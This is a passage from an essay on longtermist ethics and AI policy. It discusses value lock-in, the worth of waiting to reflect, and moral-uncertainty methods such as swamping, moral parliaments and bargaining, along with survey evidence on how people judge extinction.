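### Who would keep the options open

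As an alternative to lock-in, MacAskill proposes in his book a morally exploratory world, in which many cultures and political systems coexist and people can argue, experiment and change their minds. He does not think leaving everyone alone would produce such a world, because cultures compete, and the winners tend to be good at spreading and entrenching themselves, whether or not their values are better.

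In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson argues that MacAskill's plan needs a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values, and that such a power could impose its own values instead. Hanson is also less worried about lock-in being permanent, because he expects even a single ruler of Earth's civilisation to face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

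MacAskill can answer that liberal constitutions already work this way. They put free speech and elections beyond the reach of an ordinary majority so that people can go on disagreeing about everything else. The comparison is fair, but citizens can amend a constitution or overthrow a government that abuses it, and they might be unable to do either if AI systems controlled the police and the army. MacAskill himself warns that a world that committed only to some minimal moral norms might slide into a much more complete lock-in.

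In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi list more modest measures. Treaties on the rights of digital minds or on resources in space could expire unless countries renewed them. Countries could agree not to claim or settle other parts of the solar system for now. They could also prevent any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI, or postpone AGI by limiting developers' computing power.

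The last of these would require inspectors and penalties, and probably considerable control over AI developers. An expiry date on those powers helps only if the people who hold them can't extend it. So courts, legislatures or rival states should still be able to overrule the institution that slows AI down. That would probably make the institution slower and less effective, and a longtermist who thinks she has only months to act may not accept that.

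### What waiting is worth

A small model shows when it pays to reflect before choosing. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that two value systems are equally likely to be right, and that a future built on the wrong one is worth nothing. Choosing now succeeds half the time, so if the best future is worth 1, choosing now is worth 0.5. Reflection would raise the chance of success to 80 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that some catastrophe destroys everything in the meantime. Waiting is then worth

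0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

If c is the chance of losing everything, waiting is better when (1 − c) × 0.8 is more than 0.5, that is, when c is below 37.5 percent. If we learn nothing from reflection, the chance of success stays at 50 percent and waiting is never better, however small the risk.

The size of the future makes no difference to this limit. If the right future would hold 10²⁴ lives, both options become 10²⁴ times more valuable and their ratio stays the same. But astronomical stakes do make the losses to people alive today look tiny beside the gain from choosing well. A longtermist who uses the model to argue for patience therefore still relies on the arithmetic that worries her critics.

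The model also explains why Ord puts safety first. If the risk of catastrophe were 5 percent per century, reflection would stop being worthwhile after about nine centuries. At 0.01 percent per century, it would remain worthwhile for more than 4,000 centuries.

The result also depends on how bad a wrong choice would be. The next table changes only the value of a future built on the wrong system.

| Value of the wrong future | Choosing now | Reflecting first, at 5% risk | Highest risk at which waiting pays |
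|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.76 | 37.5% |
| Half of the best | 0.75 | 0.86 | 16.7% |
| Nine-tenths of the best | 0.95 | 0.93 | 3.1% |

If most decent futures are nearly as good as the best one, we have little to learn and should not take a 5 percent risk to learn it. Many people's intuitions support this view. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, on a restored Earth or beyond it. Most of us would not trade it for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. MacAskill and Assadi accept the intuition but are unwilling to rely on it. They argue that if there is a limit to how good the future can be, there is no matching limit to how bad it can get, so we could still lose a great deal by choosing wrongly.

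### Forethought on better futures

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of Forethought essays, focuses on improving the futures in which humanity survives rather than preventing extinction. MacAskill argues that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value we could achieve. Someone who accepts this belongs in the top row of the table and has good reason to reject Bostrom's maxipok rule, because the rule treats all OK outcomes as equal.

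MacAskill and Assadi test the rule on an imagined world in which terrorists could use engineered diseases to kill everybody. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 percent less valuable forever. They split the effect of a decision into two parts:

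change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P₀ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without the new government, and P₁ is the chance with it. K₀ and K₁ are the corresponding values of the future if we avoid catastrophe. If K₀ is 1, the government adds 0.01 to the expected value of the future by reducing the risk of catastrophe, but subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse if we avoid one, for a net loss of 0.04. Someone following the maxipok rule would count only the 0.01 gain and so would still favour the government.

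The example is useful because it gives longtermists a reason not to trade away freedom for every small gain in safety. But the conclusion could be hard on people alive today. MacAskill and Assadi would have them run a 1 percent risk of extinction, or about 82 million expected deaths, to keep all later civilisation more diverse and less authoritarian. Many people would gladly take that risk for their own freedom, but others would rather be safe. Longtermists can ask as much of present people to keep humanity's options open as to prevent its extinction.

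A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that America, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which decision-making process, to lock in. He feared that moving away from Bostrom's rule would push longtermists toward drastic unilateral acts. Postponing lock-in should be easier to negotiate than choosing what to lock in, although a country that expects to win the race for AI has little reason to postpone.

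### Will people agree after they reflect?

The model assumes that reflection raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 percent. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt we can count on an increase like this. They ask whether most people with power, given good conditions, would work out what makes the future valuable and then act on it.

People's agreement today is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more moral reflection. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but largely because these help with almost any goal. Once people have all the health and wealth they need, they will turn to what they want for its own sake, and they may disagree about that. Someone who cares only about pleasure might want to turn future minds into states of undifferentiated bliss. Someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfied preferences might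 see little value in a mind that has hardly any preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

They also question the evidence from moral progress. The modern world produced our values, so we naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction. Women, workers and enslaved people helped to win their rights by protesting and organising. Chickens cannot do this, and digital minds might not either if their makers designed them never to complain.

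Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and supply arguments that no human has thought of. But politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and a future ruler could do the same with an AI system. He might have no interest in learning that his values are wrong.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the difficulty remains whichever theory of morality is true. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the truth may be so strange that people learn it and carry on as before. If there are no such facts, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Even two people who became utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them.

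If they are right, waiting is worth less than the model suggests. With a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, reflection is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success from 50 to at least 53 percent, and pessimists may doubt that it would. If there are no moral facts, it is unclear what success means, because each person would judge the result by what she would want after reflecting. MacAskill now thinks that if humanity survives, the expected value of its future is between 5 and 10 percent of what it could be. He and Moorhouse place most of their hope in a world where some people come to care about the right things and bargain with everyone else.

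This weakens the case for a Long Reflection that ends in a single answer, but it strengthens the case against letting one group choose for everyone. If reflection would leave people divided, no group can claim that everyone would eventually have agreed to its choice.

MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a state of society that is on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. The Long Reflection would be one version of it. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still tell that a good education will help, and MacAskill thinks a society can likewise work towards things that are useful for almost any goal. He suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid wars. He would add ways of making decisions in which better arguments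 win out over time.

His list is provisional and isn't neutral. Someone who thinks people live best in small farming communities would not put technological capability on it, though she might well accept low catastrophic risk and the avoidance of war. A list of just those two goals would win wider support but give less guidance on how fast to build AI.

### Policies for people who disagree

In an earlier paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to identify what people with different values could support, without first settling whose values are right. They call their method a vector field approach. In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way someone who starts from that position should move if superintelligence is coming. They ask whether superintelligence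 gives both egalitarians and libertarians a reason to care about equality more, or differently, than they do now, but they don't tell either group how much equality is worth.

One of their arguments is that fairness requires sharing the benefits of AI with everyone who bears its risks. If a company builds a superintelligence that might kill everyone, those risks extend to a girl in a village in Azerbaijan, on another continent, who has never heard of AI. Another argument is that economic growth would make it easier to support helping the poor. If governments had spent 5 percent of world output on a basic income in 2017, each person would have received a little over $500. If the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, the same 5 percent would give everyone $40,000. Someone who cares only slightly about the poor could then support the policy, because it would do far more good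 for the same share of output.

Bostrom and colleagues call this readiness to spend a tiny share of a vast fortune on other people's values "epsilon-magnanimity". The money could pay for animal welfare or art as well as basic incomes. They also argue that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives. Most of us should therefore want power to remain widely spread as long as nobody knows who will build superintelligence first.

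These arguments are attractive because each side has to give up so little. But the method is meant to be neutral among commonly held views and interests "amongst influential actors", and the girl in Azerbaijan is not one of them. She gets a share of the benefits if the people with influence care about fairness, but she has no say in whether to take the risk. Bostrom and colleagues also note that a single extremely powerful actor could provide epsilon-magnanimity if it were at least slightly generous, in which case many values would receive some resources but only one party would decide how much.

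Their neutrality is hardest to maintain over what they call conditional stabilization. They would want someone to be able to set up intensive global surveillance, strictly suppress dangerous knowledge, or establish a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, but only if countries' failure to cooperate were leading to a catastrophe that nothing milder would prevent. Even so, a citizen who fears tyranny more than terrorism may not want anyone to have that option, for the same reasons that critics objected to Bostrom's "turnkey totalitarianism".

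Democracy may not stay fair by itself either. If digital minds win the right to vote and can copy themselves cheaply, voters would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let political power go to whoever can afford the most copies. Keeping today's rules unchanged would amount to choosing the last option.

### Who pays for the wait

Bostrom and colleagues recognise that people now alive can't wait as long as a civilisation can. They want humanity to reach its potential eventually, but also want progress fast enough for existing people to enjoy some of it. Their vector field approach leaves the balance between these goals to each person's values, so it doesn't resolve the main conflict between the interests of people now alive and the astronomical view.

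The best reply is that people today would gain little from most of what needs to wait. Hardly anyone alive would suffer if countries agreed not to claim other stars for a century, or if a treaty on digital minds expired after ten years. A hospital could use AI to design a drug before anyone decided how the galaxy should be governed. A government could therefore allow useful, reversible applications now and postpone permanent decisions.

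The two are harder to separate with AGI itself. MacAskill and Assadi count its arrival among the most important moments of lock-in, but AGI may also cure ageing and most diseases. If weaker systems could supply much of the medicine, as Bostrom thinks they might, fewer people would die during a delay. If they could not, delaying AGI to give others more time to think would mean letting the woman with a fatal illness die.

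Bostrom and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider compensating people for the risk itself, especially when the harm would kill them and no one could compensate them afterwards. They apply this principle to the risks of building AI and do not discuss delay, but it might also help with delay. A government that postponed AGI could compensate patients for the risk of dying during the wait by spending much more on ordinary medical research. This would be fairer than asking them to wait for nothing, but it would not save everyone.

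### Doubt and respect

A longtermist who protects other people's values only because her own may be wrong has less reason to do so once she feels sure. In the model, someone who is 90 percent confident in one value system expects a 90 percent chance of success if she imposes it now and a 76 percent chance if she waits. By this reasoning, she should end the discussion and impose her values whenever her confidence is above 76 percent.

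MacAskill answers that such confidence is poor evidence. People in every generation have been certain that they knew what a perfect society looks like, and their descendants have found them obviously mistaken. This is a strong reason for anyone to distrust her own certainty today. It is a weaker reason after a Long Reflection, when she might have a thousand years of argument and the best AI advisers supporting her view. By Ord's third step, which is to choose, she would have nothing left to learn from those who still disagree.

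Pluralism can also come from respect for the people who disagree. A king who tolerates heretics because they may be right will stop once he is convinced they are wrong, but if he tolerates them because their beliefs are up to them, he can continue even when he is certain they are wrong. Barrett and Schmidt's principle of public justification is closer to this respect for people's own beliefs, because a law's justification depends on whether it is acceptable to reasonable citizens, including those the government considers mistaken.

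The two kinds of pluralism would support much the same policies for a long time. They would differ if, after centuries of discussion, nine people in ten agreed on how to use the galaxy and one religious community refused to take part. If doubt was the only reason for including that community, the majority could now take its share and put it to better use. If people included the community out of respect, it could go on living in its own way, even if everyone else was sure that this wasted the resources.

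Respect for people alive today would allow a permanent constitution if they all freely agreed to it, but the people who would object may not be born for another thousand years. A pluralist who also respects those future people has a reason to keep the constitution open to amendment, even if she is certain that it is right.

A pluralist who relies on respect, and not only on doubt, would also have to respect the woman who is waiting for a cure and may not want to join a Long Reflection. A pluralist who relies only on doubt can tell the woman that her death is a small loss compared with the benefit of a better-informed choice. Respect requires giving her a reason that she could accept, which might mean letting medical AI go ahead while the permanent decisions wait.

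## Whether larger stakes should bring more influence

Anyone who wants several moral views to guide decisions about AI has to decide how much influence to give each one. That depends partly on how likely each view is to be true. It also seems to depend on how much we would lose by ignoring a view if it were true, and on the impersonal view we could lose an astronomical number of lives.

Suppose that delaying superintelligence by 50 years would lower existential risk by one percentage point. Suppose also that the future would hold 10²³ lives if humanity survived, a tenth of Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, and would last so long that losing 50 years hardly matters. On the impersonal view, the delay gains 1 percent of those lives in expectation, or 10²¹. If only people now alive count, the delay loses about 3 billion lives. This assumes that AI would have saved all of the roughly 3.1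 billion people who would die during the wait, at Bostrom's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, and subtracts the 82 million lives that the lower risk saves in expectation. The example is invented, and none of the philosophers whose methods it illustrates uses it.

### Swamping

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend treating doubt about morality much like doubt about facts. For each option, we multiply the value each moral view gives it by our credence in that view (how likely we think it is to be true), then add up the results. We choose the option with the highest total. They call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, and it is their default method when we can measure the values of different views on one scale.

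Let p be someone's credence in the impersonal view, and suppose that she otherwise believes only existing people count. If a life is worth the same on both views, she should choose the delay when

p × 10²¹ > (1 − p) × 3 × 10⁹,

which is true whenever p is more than about 3 in a trillion. She could be 99.999999 percent sure that possible people have no claim on her and still have to let 3 billion living people die for their sake. Philosophers call this swamping, because the numbers on one view are so large that her confidence in the other makes almost no difference. The result is more extreme than Greaves and MacAskill's stakes-sensitivity argument, which exempts serious side-constraints.

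Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, studied this effect for decisions that change who will exist. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, the method increasingly favours whatever is best on the total view, or on similar views that count a new life as a gain only if it is good enough. This holds even when the person using the method thinks those views are probably false.

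Still, stakes should probably count for something. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a woman, Kira, choosing between pork pie, clams and lentils. She would enjoy the pie most, and the view she finds most likely, at 40 percent, is that only human welfare matters. If that view is true, she loses only a little pleasure by ordering lentils, but if one of her other views is true, ordering the pie means paying for a serious wrong. Most of us would think it strange to let the 40 percent view decide just because it is the most likely. So we need a method that lets stakes influence Kira's choice without letting them decide the question of the 50-year delay almost regardless of what anyone believes.

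### How swamping differs from fanaticism

Swamping resembles fanaticism but is a different problem. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) defines a fanatic as someone who thinks that for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better, and that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. In fanaticism, the tiny number is usually the probability that something will happen. In the delay example, the one-percentage-point change in risk is substantial, and the number that can be tiny is the credence that possible people count.

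This difference matters because rejecting fanaticism would not prevent swamping. Someone who ignores every probability below one in a million would still take account of a 1 percent credence in the impersonal view, and at that credence the expected gain from the delay is about three billion times the expected loss.

Rejecting fanaticism is also harder than it looks. In a summary of Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) for the Global Priorities Institute, Riley Harris describes a donor with £1,500. She can buy mosquito nets that will almost certainly save a life, or fund research into simulated brains that might let valuable life continue indefinitely but are probably physically impossible. A fanatic funds the research if the possible benefit is large enough. Wilkinson accepts such conclusions because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

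One drawback of rejecting fanaticism is that it means turning down attractive trades. Suppose you are certain to save one life, and someone offers you a 99 percent chance of saving a thousand instead. She then offers to multiply the number of lives by another thousand if you give up 1 percent of your remaining chance, and she keeps repeating the offer. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 2,640 of them you have only 3 chances in a trillion of saving anyone.

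Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every theory about uncertain prospects has one of three unpleasant features. On a reckless theory, you should give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. On a timid theory, you may refuse an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories are non-transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Someone with such a theory could trade a sure thing for a series of ever riskier gambles, accept that each trade is an improvement, and still deny that the last gamble is better than the sure thing.

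Wilkinson raises a stranger problem with rejecting fanaticism, which is easiest to see if we reject it by putting a ceiling on total value. How much another billion lives matter then depends on how close the total already is to the ceiling, and the total includes everyone who has ever lived. A government deciding on the delay might need to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt, although it can't affect them. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism have to treat gambles with the same structure differently, or else let absurdly small differences in probability change their choices. They will often have to rank gambles one way while already knowing that they would rank them differently if they learned more.

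These arguments are strong enough that we can't dismiss the astronomical view merely by calling it fanatical. But they are about how to weigh probabilities once we have a measure of value. Someone who doubts that possible people count can't use them to decide how to compare 10²¹ possible lives with 3 billion existing ones.

### What the two views have in common

The figure of 3 in a trillion depends on the assumption that a life is worth the same on both views. If we instead treat extinction as equally bad on both, the delay prevents 1 percent of that loss on the impersonal view. If only existing people count, the delay leads to the loss of 3 billion of 8.2 billion lives, or 37 percent. With only the unit of measurement changed, the delay is better only for someone whose credence in the impersonal view is more than 97 percent.

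MacAskill and colleagues find the same problem when they compare total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism, on which we should maximise average rather than total well-being. If the two theories agree about how much is at stake in a world with one inhabitant, the total view outweighs the average view on almost every real question about population, but the reverse is true if they agree about a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants.

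Even saving a life can fail as a common unit for comparing moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which favours the worse off, using the example of a drug that gives someone nine more years of life. Suppose the drug has the same value on both theories. One unit of value on their version of prioritarianism then equals nine on utilitarianism if the person is 16, but about 18 if she is 64, so there is no fixed exchange rate between the theories.

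The two views in the delay example avoid that difficulty if they measure existing people's well-being in the same way. They would then agree about every choice that affects only existing people, so a life is a natural unit for comparing them. Extinction is a less natural unit, because someone who thinks possible people have no claim on us also thinks much less is lost when humanity dies out. Anyone who accepts this reasoning and maximises expected choiceworthiness cannot easily avoid swamping.

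### Scaling views to equal variance

MacAskill and colleagues propose another method for views that we cannot compare. They start from the idea that such views should have "equal say", apart from differences in credence. They argue that we achieve this by stretching or shrinking each view's values until all the views have the same variance (the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean).

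The geometrical argument for variance begins with a view on which all options are equally good, and which therefore has no influence on the choice. The further a view is from this indifference, the more influence it has. That distance equals the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so views with equal variances have equal influence.

A simpler method would treat the best option on each view as equally good and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues reject it because of cases like Sophie's. She wants to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She has a 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and a 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. The simpler method would treat her lie as just as bad as that outcome, so she would have to tell the truth. Giving the two views equal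 variances reduces the weight of the absolute ban, because the ban places nearly every option at one of two extremes.

The delay example has only two options, so scaling removes the stakes altogether. On each view, one option scores +1 and the other −1, so the delay wins if the impersonal view is more likely than not. The result would be the same if the future held 10³⁸ lives.

The best choice then depends heavily on which options are available. Suppose that officials could also choose a five-year delay that lowers existential risk by half a point. On the impersonal view, it is worth half as much as the 50-year delay. If only existing people count, it loses about 270 million lives, less than a tenth as many as the 50-year delay. The five-year delay is the best choice when credence in the impersonal view is between 14 and 62 percent. Adding this option raises the credence needed to favor the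 50-year delay from 50 to 62 percent.

Whoever writes the list of options can therefore change the outcome. MacAskill and colleagues accept a similar result in an example where a manager is choosing among three job candidates, and the withdrawal of a losing candidate changes who should get the job. They also consider scaling each view across all conceivable options instead of only the available ones. A view would then have more influence over decisions that are unusually important by its own standards, and less over others. They tentatively prefer to use the available options, partly because nobody could survey all the conceivable ones.

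They do not offer variance scaling as a general solution to swamping. They think we should use the comparison between two views if we can make one. Someone who believes a life is worth the same on both views would have to ignore that belief to scale them by variance.

### Parliaments and bargains

Newberry and Ord develop Bostrom's suggestion of a moral parliament. A person imagines that each moral view sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and that the delegates bargain and then vote. Each delegate judges the options only by his own view, so nobody has to compare values across views. In defence of his 2026 paper, Bostrom remarked that the person-affecting view might be one group in such a parliament.

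Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose someone has a 20 percent credence in the impersonal view and 80 percent in the view that only existing people count. If her 100 delegates must choose between the 50-year delay and none, the delay has a 20 percent chance of winning. The 80 delegates who oppose it therefore face an expected loss of about 600 million lives. They would do better to accept the five-year delay, which would mean losing 270 million. The other 20 would also do better, getting half the gain for certain instead of a 20 percent chance of all of it.

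A real lottery might select an option that almost everyone rejects. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord suppose that the delegates believe a lottery will decide and bargain accordingly, but the option with the most votes wins. If no compromise is available, the option the 80 delegates prefer wins.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula from economics, the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. With two views, the best option is the one that maximises

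(u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1−p).

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's values on the two views, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of the disagreement point, which is what happens without an agreement. An option can be chosen only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on both views. The formula needs no common scale. Counting the 10²¹ lives as 1 multiplies the result for every option by the same factor, so the choice stays the same.

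Moral views do not really bargain, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it unclear what the disagreement point should be. The candidates they suggest include the worst available result on each view and whatever happens if we do nothing. The choice can determine the outcome. If developers will launch AI on schedule without an agreement, any delay leaves existing people worse off than the disagreement point, and the formula rules it out whatever the credences. If a ban is already in force and would stay in force without an agreement, the formula keeps the ban.

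The table shows the results for someone with a 20 percent credence in the impersonal view.

| Method | No delay or 50 years | With a five-year delay as a third option |
|---|---|---|
| One scale, with a life worth the same on both views | 50-year delay | 50-year delay |
| Equal variance | No delay | Five-year delay |
| Moral parliament | No delay | Five-year delay, if the delegates make a deal |
| Bargaining from the worst result on each view | A 20 percent chance of the 50-year delay | Five-year delay |
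| Bargaining when no agreement means no delay | No delay | No delay |

Results also depend on how many decisions the delegates settle at once. Suppose they also have to divide a health budget. Delegates for the impersonal view might give up all influence over the budget in return for a longer delay, but they cannot offer this trade if the parliament votes on each question separately. Newberry and Ord accept that separate votes can lead to a series of decisions that every delegate considers worse than another series. Settling all the decisions together would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result.

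If the delegates can make deals across decisions, larger stakes bring a view more influence over particular choices, but its delegates have to give up influence over others. Its total influence depends only on its credence. This seems a reasonable answer to Kira's problem, and it prevents swamping. The drawback is that with three or more views, the parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Newberry and Ord regard something like this as an almost inevitable consequence of avoiding fanaticism, much as Beckstead and Thomas's result would suggest.

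In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one way of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question whether bargaining is better than a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness that scales the views first. No known method of limiting the influence of astronomical stakes avoids serious objections.

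### Trading galaxies for time

People with different values may not need to agree on a method if they can trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future in which most people have common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. The online essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a similar division between the values of one person, who wants both to party at the weekend and to maximise everyone's well-being.

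Such trades work because the groups want different things. A person who cares about people alive today might need only modest resources near Earth and want them soon. Someone who values every galaxy equally may not mind which ones she gets, or when. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that one use of resources may sometimes satisfy two views at once. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise.

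A trade of this kind could settle the dispute over the 50-year delay. Suppose that without a trade, two equally powerful groups would adopt the delay, have a 91 percent chance of survival and divide the supercluster's stars equally. If the impersonal group values only the stars it controls, it expects to get about 46 percent of what it wants (0.91 × 0.5). Now suppose that it agrees to launch without a delay in return for all the stars outside the Milky Way. The chance of survival falls to 90 percent, but those stars are at least 96 percent of the total, so the group now expects about 86 percent of what it wants. The other group saves 3 billion lives and gives up only distant stars that it had no use for.

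Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, similarly argues that groups competing for power may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one wins everything. He recommends tolerance, democracy and stronger institutions to encourage compromise.

### Where trade breaks down

The deal over the delay has a serious timing problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make contracts much easier to enforce, but the impersonal group would have to accept the early launch before any superintelligence existed. Whoever controlled the system afterwards could keep the distant stars. The impersonal group is like Parfit's driver, who must decide whether to help before he can be paid.

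People can divide galaxies, but they all have to share one launch date for superintelligence and the risk that comes with it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant propose that donors who are unsure which moral view is right split their money among charities in proportion to their credence in each view. A foundation can spend 20 percent of its budget on the far future, but a government can't launch a superintelligence for 80 percent of its citizens and protect the rest from it. The government can only look for a compromise date, which might satisfy neither group.

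Trade also achieves little if both groups want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Annie and Bob, who both value worship but serve different gods. Each could gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than with the other. They also warn that people who are easy to satisfy today may start to want more galaxies for themselves once they are rich enough to have everything they want near Earth. A bargain that would work now might therefore fail after AI has made everyone wealthy.

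Threats can make bargaining worse than having nobody to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. A government that cared little about extinction could likewise threaten to launch an unsafe system unless others gave it what it wanted. Larger stakes then bring people less influence, because those who think they have the most to lose will concede the most to avoid a disaster. If some people carry out such threats, the harm could cancel much of the value of an otherwise good future, especially on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones.

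Finally, some of those affected, such as animals, people not yet born and patients too ill to work, have nothing to offer and cannot refuse a deal that harms them. Others may bargain on their behalf. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a minority who cared about digital minds could pay the majority to treat those minds better. But this works only if somebody with power cares enough, which becomes less likely as fewer people hold power. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively recommends spreading power widely for a related reason: people who each care a little about the same moral cause can then agree to fund it together.

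### From one mind to many citizens

A person who uses an imaginary parliament to make up her own mind gives a view more seats when she thinks it is more likely to be true. If she gives it too few, she wrongs nobody, because, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, "one cannot be unfair to a theory". But when citizens disagree about AI, a government can treat them unfairly.

An official therefore cannot simply apply her own moral parliament to everyone else. Suppose she has 40 percent credence in the impersonal view, but only 1 percent of citizens accept it. If she gives the view 40 percent of the seats, she is governing by her own opinions, and if she gives it 1 percent, she is following a rule about political equality that doesn't depend on how likely the view is to be true. She needs a political justification for either choice.

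Some of the methods also depend on features that only an imaginary parliament has. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their delegates believe in a lottery that never takes place, but real voters would soon notice that no lottery was held. MacAskill and colleagues observe that dishonest rankings aren't a problem when the voters are moral views, but citizens can exaggerate how much they care in order to gain influence. A government that used proportional chances voting might also impose a 50-year delay that 80 percent of its citizens had voted against.

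Ordinary majority rule has the opposite fault of ignoring how much people care. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a majority could ban something it hardly cares about even if a minority values it enormously. Letting groups bargain across many decisions would help, since the minority could give up what matters less to it in return. But someone must first decide who gets a seat in the bargaining. If possible people had seats in proportion to their numbers, the 10²³ of them would outvote everyone alive, and the problem of swamping would return.

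Cost-benefit analysis, which Shulman and Thornley want governments to use, limits the influence of astronomical stakes in a different way. A citizen who believes that the delay would save 10²¹ lives can offer only her own money for it, so her influence can't exceed what she can afford, however large the number. A billionaire could therefore have far more influence than a nurse with the same belief, unless the government corrects for wealth.

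## What living people say they want

Cost-benefit analysis, a public vote and a bargain between groups all depend on what citizens want, and both sides have made claims about this. Cremer and Kemp say that few people share the values behind the astronomical waste argument. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse gambles that are worth taking under Bostrom's life-expectancy model. Psychologists have tested how people value humanity's future, and since 2025 pollsters have repeatedly asked about the speed of AI development.

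### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a thought experiment from Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Anyone who picks the last two thinks it is worse to lose the last fifth of humanity, and the future with it, than to lose the first four-fifths. The researchers describe people who hold this view as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

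Some participants saw one of four other versions. In the first, the victims were zebras instead of humans. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fourth, they read that survivors would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

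| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People whose main cause is existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

These percentages leave out participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order. If we include them, the British figures are 19 percent with no prompt and 67 percent with the very good future, so the shift remains large.

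The first row supports Cremer and Kemp, since people who devote themselves to existential risk see extinction very differently from everyone else. But the other rows suggest that many members of the public were simply thinking about the victims and had not rejected the value of the future. The last row is harder to interpret because it shows how people would judge extinction if they were certain of a wonderful future, which longtermists can only hope for.

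The test also sets a low bar by the standards of astronomical waste. With 8.2 billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills about 6.6 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts each death equally should therefore find extinction uniquely bad if they think the lost future is worth more than 4.9 billion present lives. The usual estimates of the future are trillions of times larger. A person could pass this test and still refuse to let 3 billion people die for one percentage point of extra safety. Failing it is also compatible with valuing the future at several billion lives.

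### Whether it is good to add happy people

To accept the astronomical view, people must also accept that creating a happy person makes the world better. Schubert and colleagues asked a separate sample of 183 Americans about this directly. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint of 4.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, found clearer support for counting possible people across nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, so they did not treat new lives as morally neutral. This is evidence that people other than philosophers hold this view.

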